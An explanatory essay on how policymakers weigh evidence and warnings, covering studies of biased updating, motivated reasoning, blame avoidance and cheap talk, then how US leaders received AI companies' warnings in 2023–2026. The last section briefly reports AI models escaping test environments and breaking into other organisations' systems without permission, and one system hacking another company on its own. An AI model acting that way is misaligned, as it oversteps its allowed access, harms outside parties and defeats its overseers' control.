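Suppose a health minister is considering a computer tool that reads medical scans. All the numbers here are invented. She expects the tool to raise the share of cancers that doctors catch early by 2 percentage points. Her belief is a bell curve, or normal distribution, centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so she thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true gain is between 0 and 4 points. A trial then estimates the gain at 6 points.

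The rule, called Bayesian updating, averages the old belief and the new estimate. It weights each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so the more precise of the two counts for more:

new mean = (m₀/v₀ + y/v) / (1/v₀ + 1/v)

Here m₀ and v₀ are the mean and variance of the minister's belief before the trial, and y and v are the trial's estimate and its variance. Another way to write the same rule is that she should move a fraction *k* of the distance from her old belief to the trial's estimate:

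new mean = m₀ + k(y − m₀), where k = v₀ / (v₀ + v)

If the trial was large and its estimate has a standard deviation of 1, *k* is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and her new belief is 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. If the trial was small and its estimate has a standard deviation of 4, *k* is 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, and her new belief is 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8. The reported gain is 6 in both cases, but her belief should change four times as much when the estimate is more precise.

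The rule also gives the doubt she should have left:

new variance = v₀v / (v₀ + v)

This comes to 0.8 after the precise trial and 3.2 after the vague one. She should still see about a 6 percent chance that the tool makes early detection worse after the vague trial, but practically none after the precise one.

Asymmetric updating means changing a belief more after good news than after equally strong bad news. If the precise trial had found a loss of 2 points instead of a gain of 6, the minister's estimate should have moved just as far in the other direction, to −1.2. If she treats every result as half a point better than it is, her estimate rises to 5.6 after the good trial but falls only to −0.8 after the bad one. If she reads both trials, they should cancel out and leave her at 2, but she ends up at about 2.4.

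Variance neglect means responding to an estimate while paying too little attention to how uncertain it is. If the minister used a weight of 0.6 for the precise trial and 0.4 for the vague one, instead of 0.8 and 0.2, she would move to 4.4 after the precise trial and 3.6 after the vague one, trusting the first too little and the second too much. When a briefing adds a range to an estimate as a caveat, a reader with variance neglect sees the range but makes little use of it.

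### Good news and wide ranges at the World Bank

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared 400 people with this rule, recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which lend to developing countries. About a fifth were government officials, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. The officials were not elected politicians, but Vivalt and Coville point out that more senior people often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from officials like these.

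Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an imagined programme, such as free school meals, on school enrolment. They then saw a bar chart of two imagined studies, including a result two percentage points better or worse than they had predicted. Some charts had narrow confidence intervals (the range around an estimate), some had wide ones and some had none. Participants then assigned probabilities again, which let the researchers calculate *k* for each answer.

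The officials initially expected more from the programmes than the researchers did and were more confident in those expectations, although they reported knowing less about such programmes.

People who received good news gave the new results more weight than people who received bad news, by about 0.17. The size of this gap depends on which answers are included. In theory the weight, *k*, should lie between 0 and 1, but only 55 percent of answers fell in that range. In the others, people moved away from the evidence or overshot it. Vivalt and Coville got the gap of 0.17 by including weights from −0.5 to 1.5, reasoning that some people had set the on-screen sliders imprecisely. When they kept only weights between 0 and 1, the gap fell to 0.08, which could be due to chance.

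The evidence for variance neglect is weaker. Only one of the three main tests found a statistically significant effect, and the test that used every answer gave an estimate slightly in the opposite direction. Participants also responded to uncertainty in another part of the study, where 308 people divided real money between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen person's decision. When the studies of cash payments had wide intervals, the share going to those payments fell by 8.4 percentage points and the share for research rose by 5.7. However, wide intervals did not weaken people's response to a higher estimate.

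Vivalt and Coville simulated the effect of both biases over time. After six studies, a typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 points where the rule gives 4.1. The participant would also be too certain, with a range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. For a warning, the excess certainty matters more than the extra 0.4 points. In the cancer example, if the minister's range after the vague trial were too narrow by the same proportion, she would put the chance of harm at about 1 percent instead of 6 percent.

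The officials, aid staff and researchers differed significantly in their initial beliefs, but not in how biased they were. The typical official reacted as if results were 0.52 points better than they were, compared with 0.22 for aid staff and 0.18 for researchers. With only about 80 officials in the study, that difference could be due to chance. An extra sample of online workers showed similar biases. The study therefore gives no good evidence that expertise protects people from these errors, or that officials are especially prone to them.

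The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute summarises a study in which policymakers and members of the American public learned that a large trial had produced a disappointing result. The policymakers lowered their opinion of the programme, as they should have, but they also became less keen on running experiments. The public's support for experiments stayed high. Leaders who react as the policymakers did will have fewer trials to detect later failures.

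### Two schools in Denmark

For Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, 954 Danish city councillors answered a survey in late 2014. They first gave their views on whether public bodies or private companies are better at running public services, which is a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Later in the survey they saw some invented figures and had to say which of two suppliers performed best. This is one of the tables:

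| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

The correct answer is the private school, where 47 of 56 parents were satisfied (84 percent), compared with 107 of 139 at the public school (77 percent). The public school looks better at first glance because it has more than twice as many satisfied parents.

Some councillors saw the same numbers with the schools labelled only "School A" and "School B". About three-quarters of them answered correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. When the labels were "public" and "private", politics made a large difference. For the table above, the study's estimates imply that about 98 percent of the strongest supporters of private provision would choose correctly, but only about 56 percent of the strongest supporters of public provision, close to the 50 percent expected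 from guessing.

Politicians on the right showed the bias too. When the numbers were swapped so that the public school came out ahead, the strongest supporters of private provision did badly at interpreting them. The bias also appeared with road maintenance, a less political subject, though only one of the two comparisons there was statistically significant. Ordinary Danes who took the same survey showed a similar bias overall.

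Baekgaard and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that protects a conclusion one already wants. A councillor who favours public schools may see 107 satisfied parents, like the answer and stop there, while one who favours private schools has a reason to go on and calculate the share of parents who are satisfied.

The question asked councillors to judge fictitious schools from the table alone. A councillor with good reasons to think public schools are usually better might still have combined that knowledge with the figures, which would be sensible Bayesian updating but not what the question asked for. Some councillors may also have understood the numbers and still answered in favour of their side, as people sometimes do on factual survey questions when they have nothing at stake.

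The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the bias. To test this, they showed councillors two providers' recovery results for one, three or five kinds of injury or operation. The same provider did better for every kind, succeeding with about 83 percent of patients, compared with about 75 percent for the other.

The extra rows seemed to strengthen the influence of prior attitudes. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and its strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from supporters, who more often found the correct answer when it favoured their view, while opponents' answers changed little. This finding is fairly fragile, because the increase was statistically significant for five rows but not for three, and neither increase was significant when the public provider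 was better. Still, there was no sign that more evidence helped the councillors who most needed to change their minds.

### Having to defend the answer

Politicians normally have to explain their decisions in public, which might make them more careful. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested this with 889 Danish councillors and a similar table about care for the elderly. They told some councillors beforehand that they would have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for discussion with someone who disagreed.

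| Who answered | Had to justify the answer? | Correct when the figures went most against their views | Correct when the figures suited them best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | No | 57% | 92% |
| Councillors | Yes | 44% | 98% |
| Public | No | 32% | 83% |
| Public | Yes | 47% | 81% |

Having to justify an answer made politicians rely more on their attitudes. It seemed to make members of the public rely on theirs less, though that result on its own could be due to chance.

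In a related experiment, councillors who had to justify their answer spent 29 seconds looking at the figures, compared with 24 seconds for the others. They may have spent some of the extra time looking for arguments. The effect appeared among councillors who had been in office for at least five years, but not among those elected the year before. Experienced councillors tended to cite the figures when the figures suited them, and otherwise turned more often to other considerations, such as fairness or staff training.

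Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn this on the job, because voters punish them for changing position. But their instructions also asked councillors what they would emphasise "to persuade the other person that your evaluation is correct", which is a request for advocacy. Asking them for the strongest evidence against their own answer might have had a different effect. The data on these 889 councillors appear to come from the same 2014 survey as the schools experiment, so the two articles do not independently confirm that Danish politicians misread unwelcome figures.

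The officials who prepare briefings may be less prone to this error. Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, gave similar tables to unelected officials in Belgium's Flemish government. The officials read the figures well and showed only limited evidence of motivated reasoning. Hints that a subject was politically important made no difference. However, the paper cites an earlier study in which local politicians and officials were about equally biased in their preferences between service providers.

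### Politicians who moved towards the evidence

Other experiments give more hopeful results. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed American state and local policymakers, mostly elected but including some legislative staff. On each of three subjects, about half of the policymakers asked about it, chosen at random, read a sentence on what university experts had concluded: that genetically modified foods are safe to eat, that giving clean needles to drug users does not increase drug use, and that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing.

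Policymakers who read the sentence were closer to the experts' position than those who did not, by 8 percent of the scale on modified food and 9 percent on rent control. The 4 percent difference on needle exchanges could be due to chance. Lee then showed the sentence to those who had not seen it and asked them again. This time views moved a little on all three subjects, but the repeated question began "In light of this information", which may encourage people to change their answer.

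Members of both parties became more opposed to a ban on modified crops. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means strong opposition, Democrats went from about 0.51 to 0.59 and Republicans from 0.61 to 0.70. The gap between the parties did not close, because both shifted by about the same amount.

In an online appendix, Lee counted how many policymakers sided with the experts instead of measuring average movement. On rent control, the sentence raised the share of Democrats who opposed the policy from 13 to 18 percent, and the share of Republicans from 49 to 70 percent. The evidence persuaded more of the people who already had political reasons to welcome it. Lee takes this as a sign that politicians want both to be accurate and to protect their party's position. Averages can hide a bias like this because many policymakers in the party that already agreed with the experts were near the end of the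 scale and had little room to move.

*Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, by Daniel Bergan and three co-authors in Good Authority, describes an experiment with 232 elected local policymakers in the United States, including mayors, councillors and school board members. Each read either strong or weak evidence about two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, self-defence laws and a policing strategy called focused deterrence. The strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, while the weak evidence came from a single small study or an anecdote, such as a news story about one cash programme in Alabama.

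In an experiment with policymakers, strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely moved it. Conservatives rated the quality of strong evidence for cash assistance lower than others did, but ideology made little difference to how policymakers rated evidence on self-defence laws or policing. Strong evidence raised support for all four policies, so the experiment tested how policymakers respond to encouraging findings but not how they respond to warnings.

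Lee's experts turned policymakers against rent control, while the research chosen by Bergan and his colleagues raised policymakers' support for it by more than a point. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since rent control can help existing tenants without adding to the supply of cheap housing. But they show that a briefer can sway politicians who are open to evidence by choosing which evidence to present.

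*How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, reports experiments with mayors in Brazil, who are directly elected and have considerable personal power over local policy. The mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of research, and they changed their beliefs in response. In a separate experiment, the researchers told mayors that reminder letters help to collect taxes and gave them a template, which made their municipalities more likely to adopt the policy. The mayors also considered the quality of evidence, paying more for studies with large samples, according to *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a summary of the study.

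Who delivers a message can matter even when the message is uncontroversial. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues report on a study in which think tanks and newspapers with opposing ideologies, and a research institution with no obvious ideology, told local policymakers about a cheap, effective and non-ideological policy. Policymakers were 65 percent more likely to adopt it when the sender shared their ideology.

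### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the studies covered different subjects. Danish parties have fought over private provision for decades, while mayors have rarely campaigned against reminder letters. But rent control divides American parties, and the policymakers in Lee's study still updated their beliefs about it, while some Danish councillors were biased even about road maintenance. A politician's past public statements may matter more than how controversial the subject is. Experienced councillors, who have more positions to defend, were the ones who became more biased when they had to justify themselves.

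How the evidence is presented probably matters too. Lee told policymakers in one sentence what the experts had concluded. The Danish councillors had to divide one number by another to reach the conclusion, and about a quarter got it wrong even with neutral labels. When a calculation is easy to get wrong, politicians can more easily make a mistake that suits their existing views, and a vaguely worded range of risk may have the same effect.

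Researchers also measured different things. In the Danish experiments, they counted who found the one right answer. Lee measured whether people's views differed from what they would otherwise have been. A politician can misread an awkward table and still shift somewhat toward a clear statement from experts, so both findings can be true of the same person. Of the three studies, only the Brazilian one also recorded what governments did.

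The studies also disagree about how much decision-makers account for uncertainty. Vivalt and Coville found that their participants somewhat neglected it, while the Brazilian mayors and American policymakers favoured stronger evidence. One likely reason is that a large sample is easier to appreciate than a narrow confidence interval. Vivalt and Coville's participants responded more to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent intervals.

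*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians treated imprecise estimates and unrepresentative samples as less informative, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. Lack of training is part of the problem. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026), a course on using evidence improved local politicians' understanding of statistics and made them willing to pay more for research, but political pressures still affected how they used it.

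### From these experiments to a mixed briefing

None of these experiments described both the benefits and the risks of a technology to politicians, or told them that a harm was more likely or more severe than they had thought. Lee's sentences on modified food and clean needles reassured people about a feared harm, and the one on rent control contradicted a hoped-for benefit. For Vivalt and Coville's participants, bad news meant that a programme worked less well than they expected. These experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence of how politicians respond to warnings.

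If the preference for good news carries over, a briefing with equally strong evidence of benefit and harm would leave its readers slightly too hopeful, like the minister in the example who ended at 2.4 instead of 2. But which news counts as good depends on the reader. A minister who has promoted a technology has two reasons to underweight a warning, because it is disappointing and politically awkward. For a minister who has opposed the technology, the warning is bad news about the world but supports her position, so the two biases work against each other.

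A warning will probably influence a minister most if it reaches her before she has taken a public position and states its conclusion instead of leaving her to calculate it. Once she is committed, more warnings of the same sort may do little. Officials also cannot count on the prospect of a parliamentary debate to make her read the risks more fairly, since experienced councillors in Denmark let their attitudes influence their reading of the figures more when they knew they would have to defend their answer.

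## Why leaders may discount or set aside a warning they have heard

The Danish councillors who picked the wrong school misinterpreted the figures, but leaders can also set a warning aside without making any mistake. Acting on it may lose them votes, repeating it may weaken the case for a policy, or the person giving it may have something to gain. A clearer briefing would do little to change these reasons.

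### Votes for prevention

Acting on a warning often means spending money now to prevent a harm that may never come. If the safeguard works, voters see nothing to be grateful for. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether Americans reward such spending. They compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 counties with the presidential vote from 1988 to 2004, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They followed each county over time and allowed for national swings, so a county's lasting political loyalties or exposure to floods cannot explain the results.

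Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by almost 0.8 percentage points, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Yet preparedness seems to have been a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent increase in this spending, about $6.7 million, reduced later damage by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so each dollar saved:

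0.00105 × $47 billion / $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

Each dollar spent saved an estimated total of about $15, counting later cycles and allowing for interest and wear. This is an average over past projects. The next dollar would probably save less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent work first.

Voters ignored even projects that a president started and finished within one term, so confusion over which president deserved credit probably doesn't explain their response. They also rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not collective help such as clearing debris.

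Voters may value prevention but not hear about it. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69 percent would put prevention before relief, while 20 percent preferred the reverse. Participants also judged an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. The extra spending gained the governor 3.3 times as much support when it went to prevention as when it went to relief. Voters approved 9 of 11 real referendums on disaster prevention, a slightly higher share than for referendums in general.

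The two studies are compatible because election results reflect what voters reward given what they know, while participants in the survey learned exactly what the governor had done. Politicians may also understand the danger but misjudge their voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor's *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022) found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief, but state legislators said they responded less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, tells officials that a backlash is unlikely provided the project is bipartisan, avoids waste and is explained, but those conditions are hard to meet.

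In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational and know that the government spends too little on prevention, yet would punish a politician who spent more. They would do this because they cannot see the politician's motives, and so cannot tell whether a flood wall is meant to protect the town or mainly to enrich a contractor.

All of this work concerns natural disasters and epidemics. Support for a safeguard on a new technology may be harder to win, because the safeguard can delay a benefit the minister hoped to announce.

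### The warning on file

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains, so a politician who avoids blame for this reason is judging them correctly. The tactics he lists include keeping an issue off the agenda and "passing the buck".

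His argument implies that a minister may prefer not to receive a warning in writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident. An accident would cost the minister 20 units of public support if nobody had warned her, but 100 if journalists found a memo that she had ignored. Pausing the project costs 3 either way. Her expected cost of going ahead is:

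without the memo: 0.05 × 20 = 1  with the memo: 0.05 × 100 = 5

The leader pauses only if she has the memo. She would rather not have it, since her expected loss is 3 with it and 1 without it, but once it is on file, fear of blame makes her act on it. Written warnings are therefore less welcome than spoken ones but more effective, at least when the loss from pausing is small enough. If that loss were 10, she would go ahead with or without the memo, and the memo would affect only the size of the later scandal.

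Public servants who expect to be blamed for poor results may list every conceivable risk to protect themselves, which makes it harder for a minister to tell which risks are serious. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan, who found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance.

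Avoiding blame may not help leaders politically. Survey experiments in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. Evidence that leaders avoid written warnings is also limited. *On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, calls these motives often observed but little studied.

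### A policy to sell

Leaders who need public support for a policy have another reason to dislike doubts. According to *The Limits of Intelligence*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of an article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, presidents need intelligence to back the policies they are selling, and they usually prefer confidence in one option to an analyst's doubts. Jervis added that presidents need to sleep at night. Wanting reassurance is closer to motivated reasoning, but a leader seeking public support can dislike doubts without making any error, because opponents can quote a heavily qualified report.

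The Wilson Quarterly gives the example of Iraq, where the US government ignored its own analysts' doubts that Saddam Hussein was working with Al Qaeda and that an invasion could lead to a stable country. President Bush also left the experts' dispute over the aluminium tubes out of his speech, which fits the argument, but a president trying to win support for a war would do that whatever he privately thought of the tubes.

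According to War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, Jervis thought conflict between policymakers and intelligence officers was guaranteed. James Steinberg, who has worked on both sides, agrees that policymakers want a certainty that analysis cannot provide. But some policymakers ask to hear the doubts. Davis's *Paul Wolfowitz on Intel* reports that Wolfowitz, a former senior Pentagon official, thought assessments served policymakers badly when they buried honest debate in compromise language and ignored unlikely events with large consequences. Wolfowitz later became a leading advocate of invading Iraq. A leader may want to hear about uncertainty before making a decision but want certainty when defending it.

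### Cheap talk

A leader may also doubt the motives of the person giving the warning. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it takes no effort and carries no penalty, and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things, a rational listener can still learn from such messages, but only in rough terms.

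Suppose that a technology's danger lies anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and that only a campaigner knows the true level. The minister wants the strictness of the rules to match the danger, so a danger of 40 should get rules of strictness 40. The campaigner always wants them 10 points stricter. If the minister believed exact figures, the campaigner would report 50 when the danger was 40. The minister would learn to subtract 10, so the campaigner would start adding 20, and the figures would soon become meaningless.

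Two vague messages can work where exact figures fail. The campaigner says "low" if the danger is below 30 and "high" if it is above. The minister responds with the midpoint of each range, which is 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the campaigner wants rules of 40, which is equally far from both responses:

40 − 15 = 65 − 40 = 25

When the danger is below 30, she prefers the response to "low", and when it is above 30, the response to "high", so she has no reason to lie. With a gap of 10 between what the two want, a finer set of messages would not be believable. If the gap were 2, they could use up to five grades of danger. If it were 25 or more, the minister would learn nothing and should choose 50.

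The minister in this example reasons perfectly but still sets rules at a level of 65 when the danger is 95. The campaigner would use the same word for a grave warning and a moderate one, so she cannot tell them apart.

If the speaker is instead a company that wants rules 10 points looser than the minister does, the dividing line moves up to 70, and the minister responds to "high" with 85. The same warning deserves more weight when the speaker would rather not give it. George Keyworth's doubts about the X-ray laser deserved extra weight because he supported the missile defence programme it belonged to.

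A speaker can also restore credibility by doing something costly that only a sincere speaker would find worthwhile. Suppose postponing a product costs a company 30. The company expects an immediate release to cost it 50 in lawsuits and lost customers if it thinks the product is dangerous, but only 5 if it thinks the product is safe, so it would postpone only if it believed its own warning.

Postponing a product is not good evidence that a company believes its own warning if the company profits from being believed. If the warning led to rules that hurt its competitors and were worth 40 to it, the company would postpone even a product it thought safe, because it would give up 30 to gain 45. AI companies faced a similar suspicion in 2026. Even when a postponement does show what the company believes, that belief may be wrong.

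The other remedy is to use a source with no stake in the answer, or to give the minister a way to check it. But politicians often disagree about which sources are independent. Real briefings work better than the model predicts, because advisers return year after year and have reputations to lose.

### When a warning becomes a party matter

In late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson and colleagues asked American state legislators whom they would listen to on AI. They received 129 responses, from about 2 percent of the legislators they emailed. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. But on AI's ethical and social effects, both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven kinds of source.

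The parties also agreed about risk in general. Asked to choose between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address. But they disagreed about particular uses. For example, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

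The researchers then followed four cases in three states, treating the two Illinois bills as one case.

| Bill | Harm that supporters stressed | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software that scores defendants before trial | Racial bias, then secrecy | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI that assesses video interviews | Applicants not being told | Support from both parties |
| Illinois 2021, an amendment on hiring | Racial bias | Some Republicans opposed |
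| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Along party lines |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including discrimination | Republicans divided |

In Idaho, supporters of a bill first warned that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied that there was a problem. The bill's Republican sponsor then argued that, whether or not the software was biased, nobody could see inside the "black box". Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept one that opened it to public inspection.

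The bill's main outside supporter was a trade group whose members insure bail and would lose business if courts relied on risk scores instead of bail. Legislators had good reason to discount its warning. But the final bill would let others inspect the software for bias, so legislators could support it without trusting the group.

When Colorado legislators considered a bill on insurance pricing, they heard from industry groups on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, but from no academics. A year later, six academics testified in favour of restricting facial recognition, and that bill won Republican votes, including those of some vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped, but the two cases also differed in other ways. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, and the technology's users were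 divided about it.

In these cases, party loyalty tended to displace technical questions when a warning concerned a harm the parties were already fighting over, especially race. The proposed remedy also mattered. In the survey, 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans favoured formal regulation, so a Republican might accept a warning in full and still vote against the bill. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they cannot say how often party conflict caused a warning to be dropped earlier in the process.

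### Telling incentives from bias

A leader who fears the voters and one who misreads the evidence may make the same decision, so it can be hard to tell from the decision why a warning was set aside. *Learning about Voter Rationality* describes a similar problem in the study of elections. Voters who turn against a president after a flood may be blaming him for the weather, or they may have learned from the flood how well he governs. In the same way, a minister who tightens the rules only after an accident may have learned from it that the people who warned her were reliable.

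Researchers could separate some of these explanations by asking leaders in confidence how likely they think the harm is. A minister who privately gives the same probability as the briefer but plays down the danger in public is probably responding to an incentive. If her private estimate is much lower, she may be biased or distrust the source.

A researcher could distinguish bias from distrust by attributing the same warning to different sources. A minister who discounts advice only because she distrusts its source should give the warning more weight when it goes against the source's interests, whether or not she likes the conclusion. A minister who is protecting a conclusion should resist an unwelcome warning even from a neutral source. Local policymakers prefer advice from senders who share their ideology, but this could reflect either bias or distrust, because people with similar goals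 have less reason to mislead each other.

The Danish school tables are better evidence of bias because there was no source to distrust. Paying councillors for correct answers would help show how many misread the table and how many simply sided with their party.

An incentive to defend a project can also become a bias, because a minister who defends it for years may come to believe what she says. Researchers could detect this by privately asking her to estimate the risk before she publicly commits to the project and again afterwards.

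## How elected leaders received AI developers' briefings, 2023 to 2026

The heads of the largest AI companies have told politicians for years that their products could do great good and great harm. Little is known about how likely those politicians privately think the harm is. The evidence consists mostly of what the companies said, what leaders repeated and what governments did next.

### The Senate in 2023

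Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He described the technology's promise and asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then replaced this warning with a more familiar one, suggesting that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, which was the senator's own worst fear. Altman spoke only about jobs until another witness pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. He then said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

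That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed forums with company heads, scientists and critics. In 2024 a bipartisan working group he had formed recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of this, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, told reporters that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". President Joe Biden had issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, but Donald Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office.

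### The call to slow down

By the summer of 2026, the companies were reporting actual incidents as well as fears. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which a model reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI and Meta reported that their models had also reached beyond their tests. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development.

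Around 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company and its rivals must slow down. He promised to let outside evaluators work with access to Anthropic's internal systems. He also asked the government for a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so the companies could coordinate on safety. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match him, and that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, agreed too.

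Reporters asked Trump about it on 13 September at his golf resort in Ireland. "We can put guardrails," he said, but he complained that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He added that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". The next day he called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy".

The warning had plainly reached the president, and he gave three reasons for setting it aside. He said he did not believe it, he distrusted the people raising it, and he thought the race with China mattered more. Only the third reason involves weighing the harm against another goal, since someone who thinks a harm will not happen has no need to weigh it. It is hard to know which reason moved him, because a politician speaking to reporters may pick the argument that sounds best.

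Not everyone in Washington shared Trump's disbelief. House Democrats arranged a private meeting on AI for that week, and Senator Bernie Sanders invited his colleagues to a briefing with experts. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had just opened an investigation into OpenAI because one of its systems had hacked into another AI company on its own. But the House speaker, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House, and the companies disagreed about legislation, so a senator who wanted to act on their chief executives' warning would have heard conflicting advice. OpenAI was the most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared those talks would let the industry police itself.

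### Lunch at the White House

On 29 September Trump hosted a lunch for more than two dozen technology leaders. Those attending included Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who came in Altman's place.

What the executives told Trump in private is mostly unknown. Stanciuc (2026), in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*, reports that an unnamed chief executive who attended said Amodei had raised safety concerns. The account relies on this one witness and does not include Amodei's words or Trump's reply. On his way in, Alex Karp of the data company Palantir had said that the industry must admit the risks it already knew about. Trump described an "unbelievable feeling in this room" and said that the executives wanted to do the right things.

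The guests disagreed about AI's risks. Huang and Zuckerberg had both played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left. A president with no technical training who hears Amodei warn and Huang reassure has some excuse for concluding that the experts have not settled the matter. But Huang sells chips to AI companies, which would buy fewer if they slowed down, so his reassurance deserved somewhat less weight.

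Trump had also taken a public position earlier that day, before he spoke to the press in the afternoon. At the launch of a government chatbot, he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology bigger than the industrial revolution. He now had a position to defend, like a councillor who has already argued for private schools.

### Half an hour on the driveway

After lunch Trump walked out to the White House driveway with Johnson and the executives and took questions for about half an hour. Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a timed transcript, opens with a reporter asking who should be accountable when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, commits a crime such as hacking. Trump replied, "It's not AI, it's SI," and said the official name was now "super intelligence". He had earlier argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

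Another reporter asked the president what a bad actor could do with the technology, based on what he had heard from his intelligence people. He began, "Well, I tell you, a good actor can do tremendous in terms of medical", and went on to describe medical solutions "that are incredible".

Politicians often turn awkward questions towards good news, whatever they believe, and this question invited Trump to discuss secret intelligence in front of cameras. His answer may still reflect the affect heuristic, with a good feeling about the technology crowding out a question about its dangers, but the opening of an answer is weak evidence about a person's whole view of a risk.

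The speaking times also need careful interpretation. Amodei spoke for 36 of the session's 1,913 seconds, or about 2 percent. He said that "the technology has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump spoke for 1,076 seconds, the reporters for 362 and Johnson for 95. The seven executives shared the remaining 379 seconds, so none of them spoke for long. Musk, Amodei and Brockman, whose companies had called for a slower pace, spoke for 156 seconds in total, and Huang and Zuckerberg for 153. By this crude count the two camps had about equal time, although Musk may have used his 94 seconds for something other than a warning.

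All of this describes a press session. An executive who said little on the driveway may have said more over lunch, and Trump may have responded differently in private.

### What the accord kept and left out

The written result was a two-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, signed by Trump, Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train the most advanced models:

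- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

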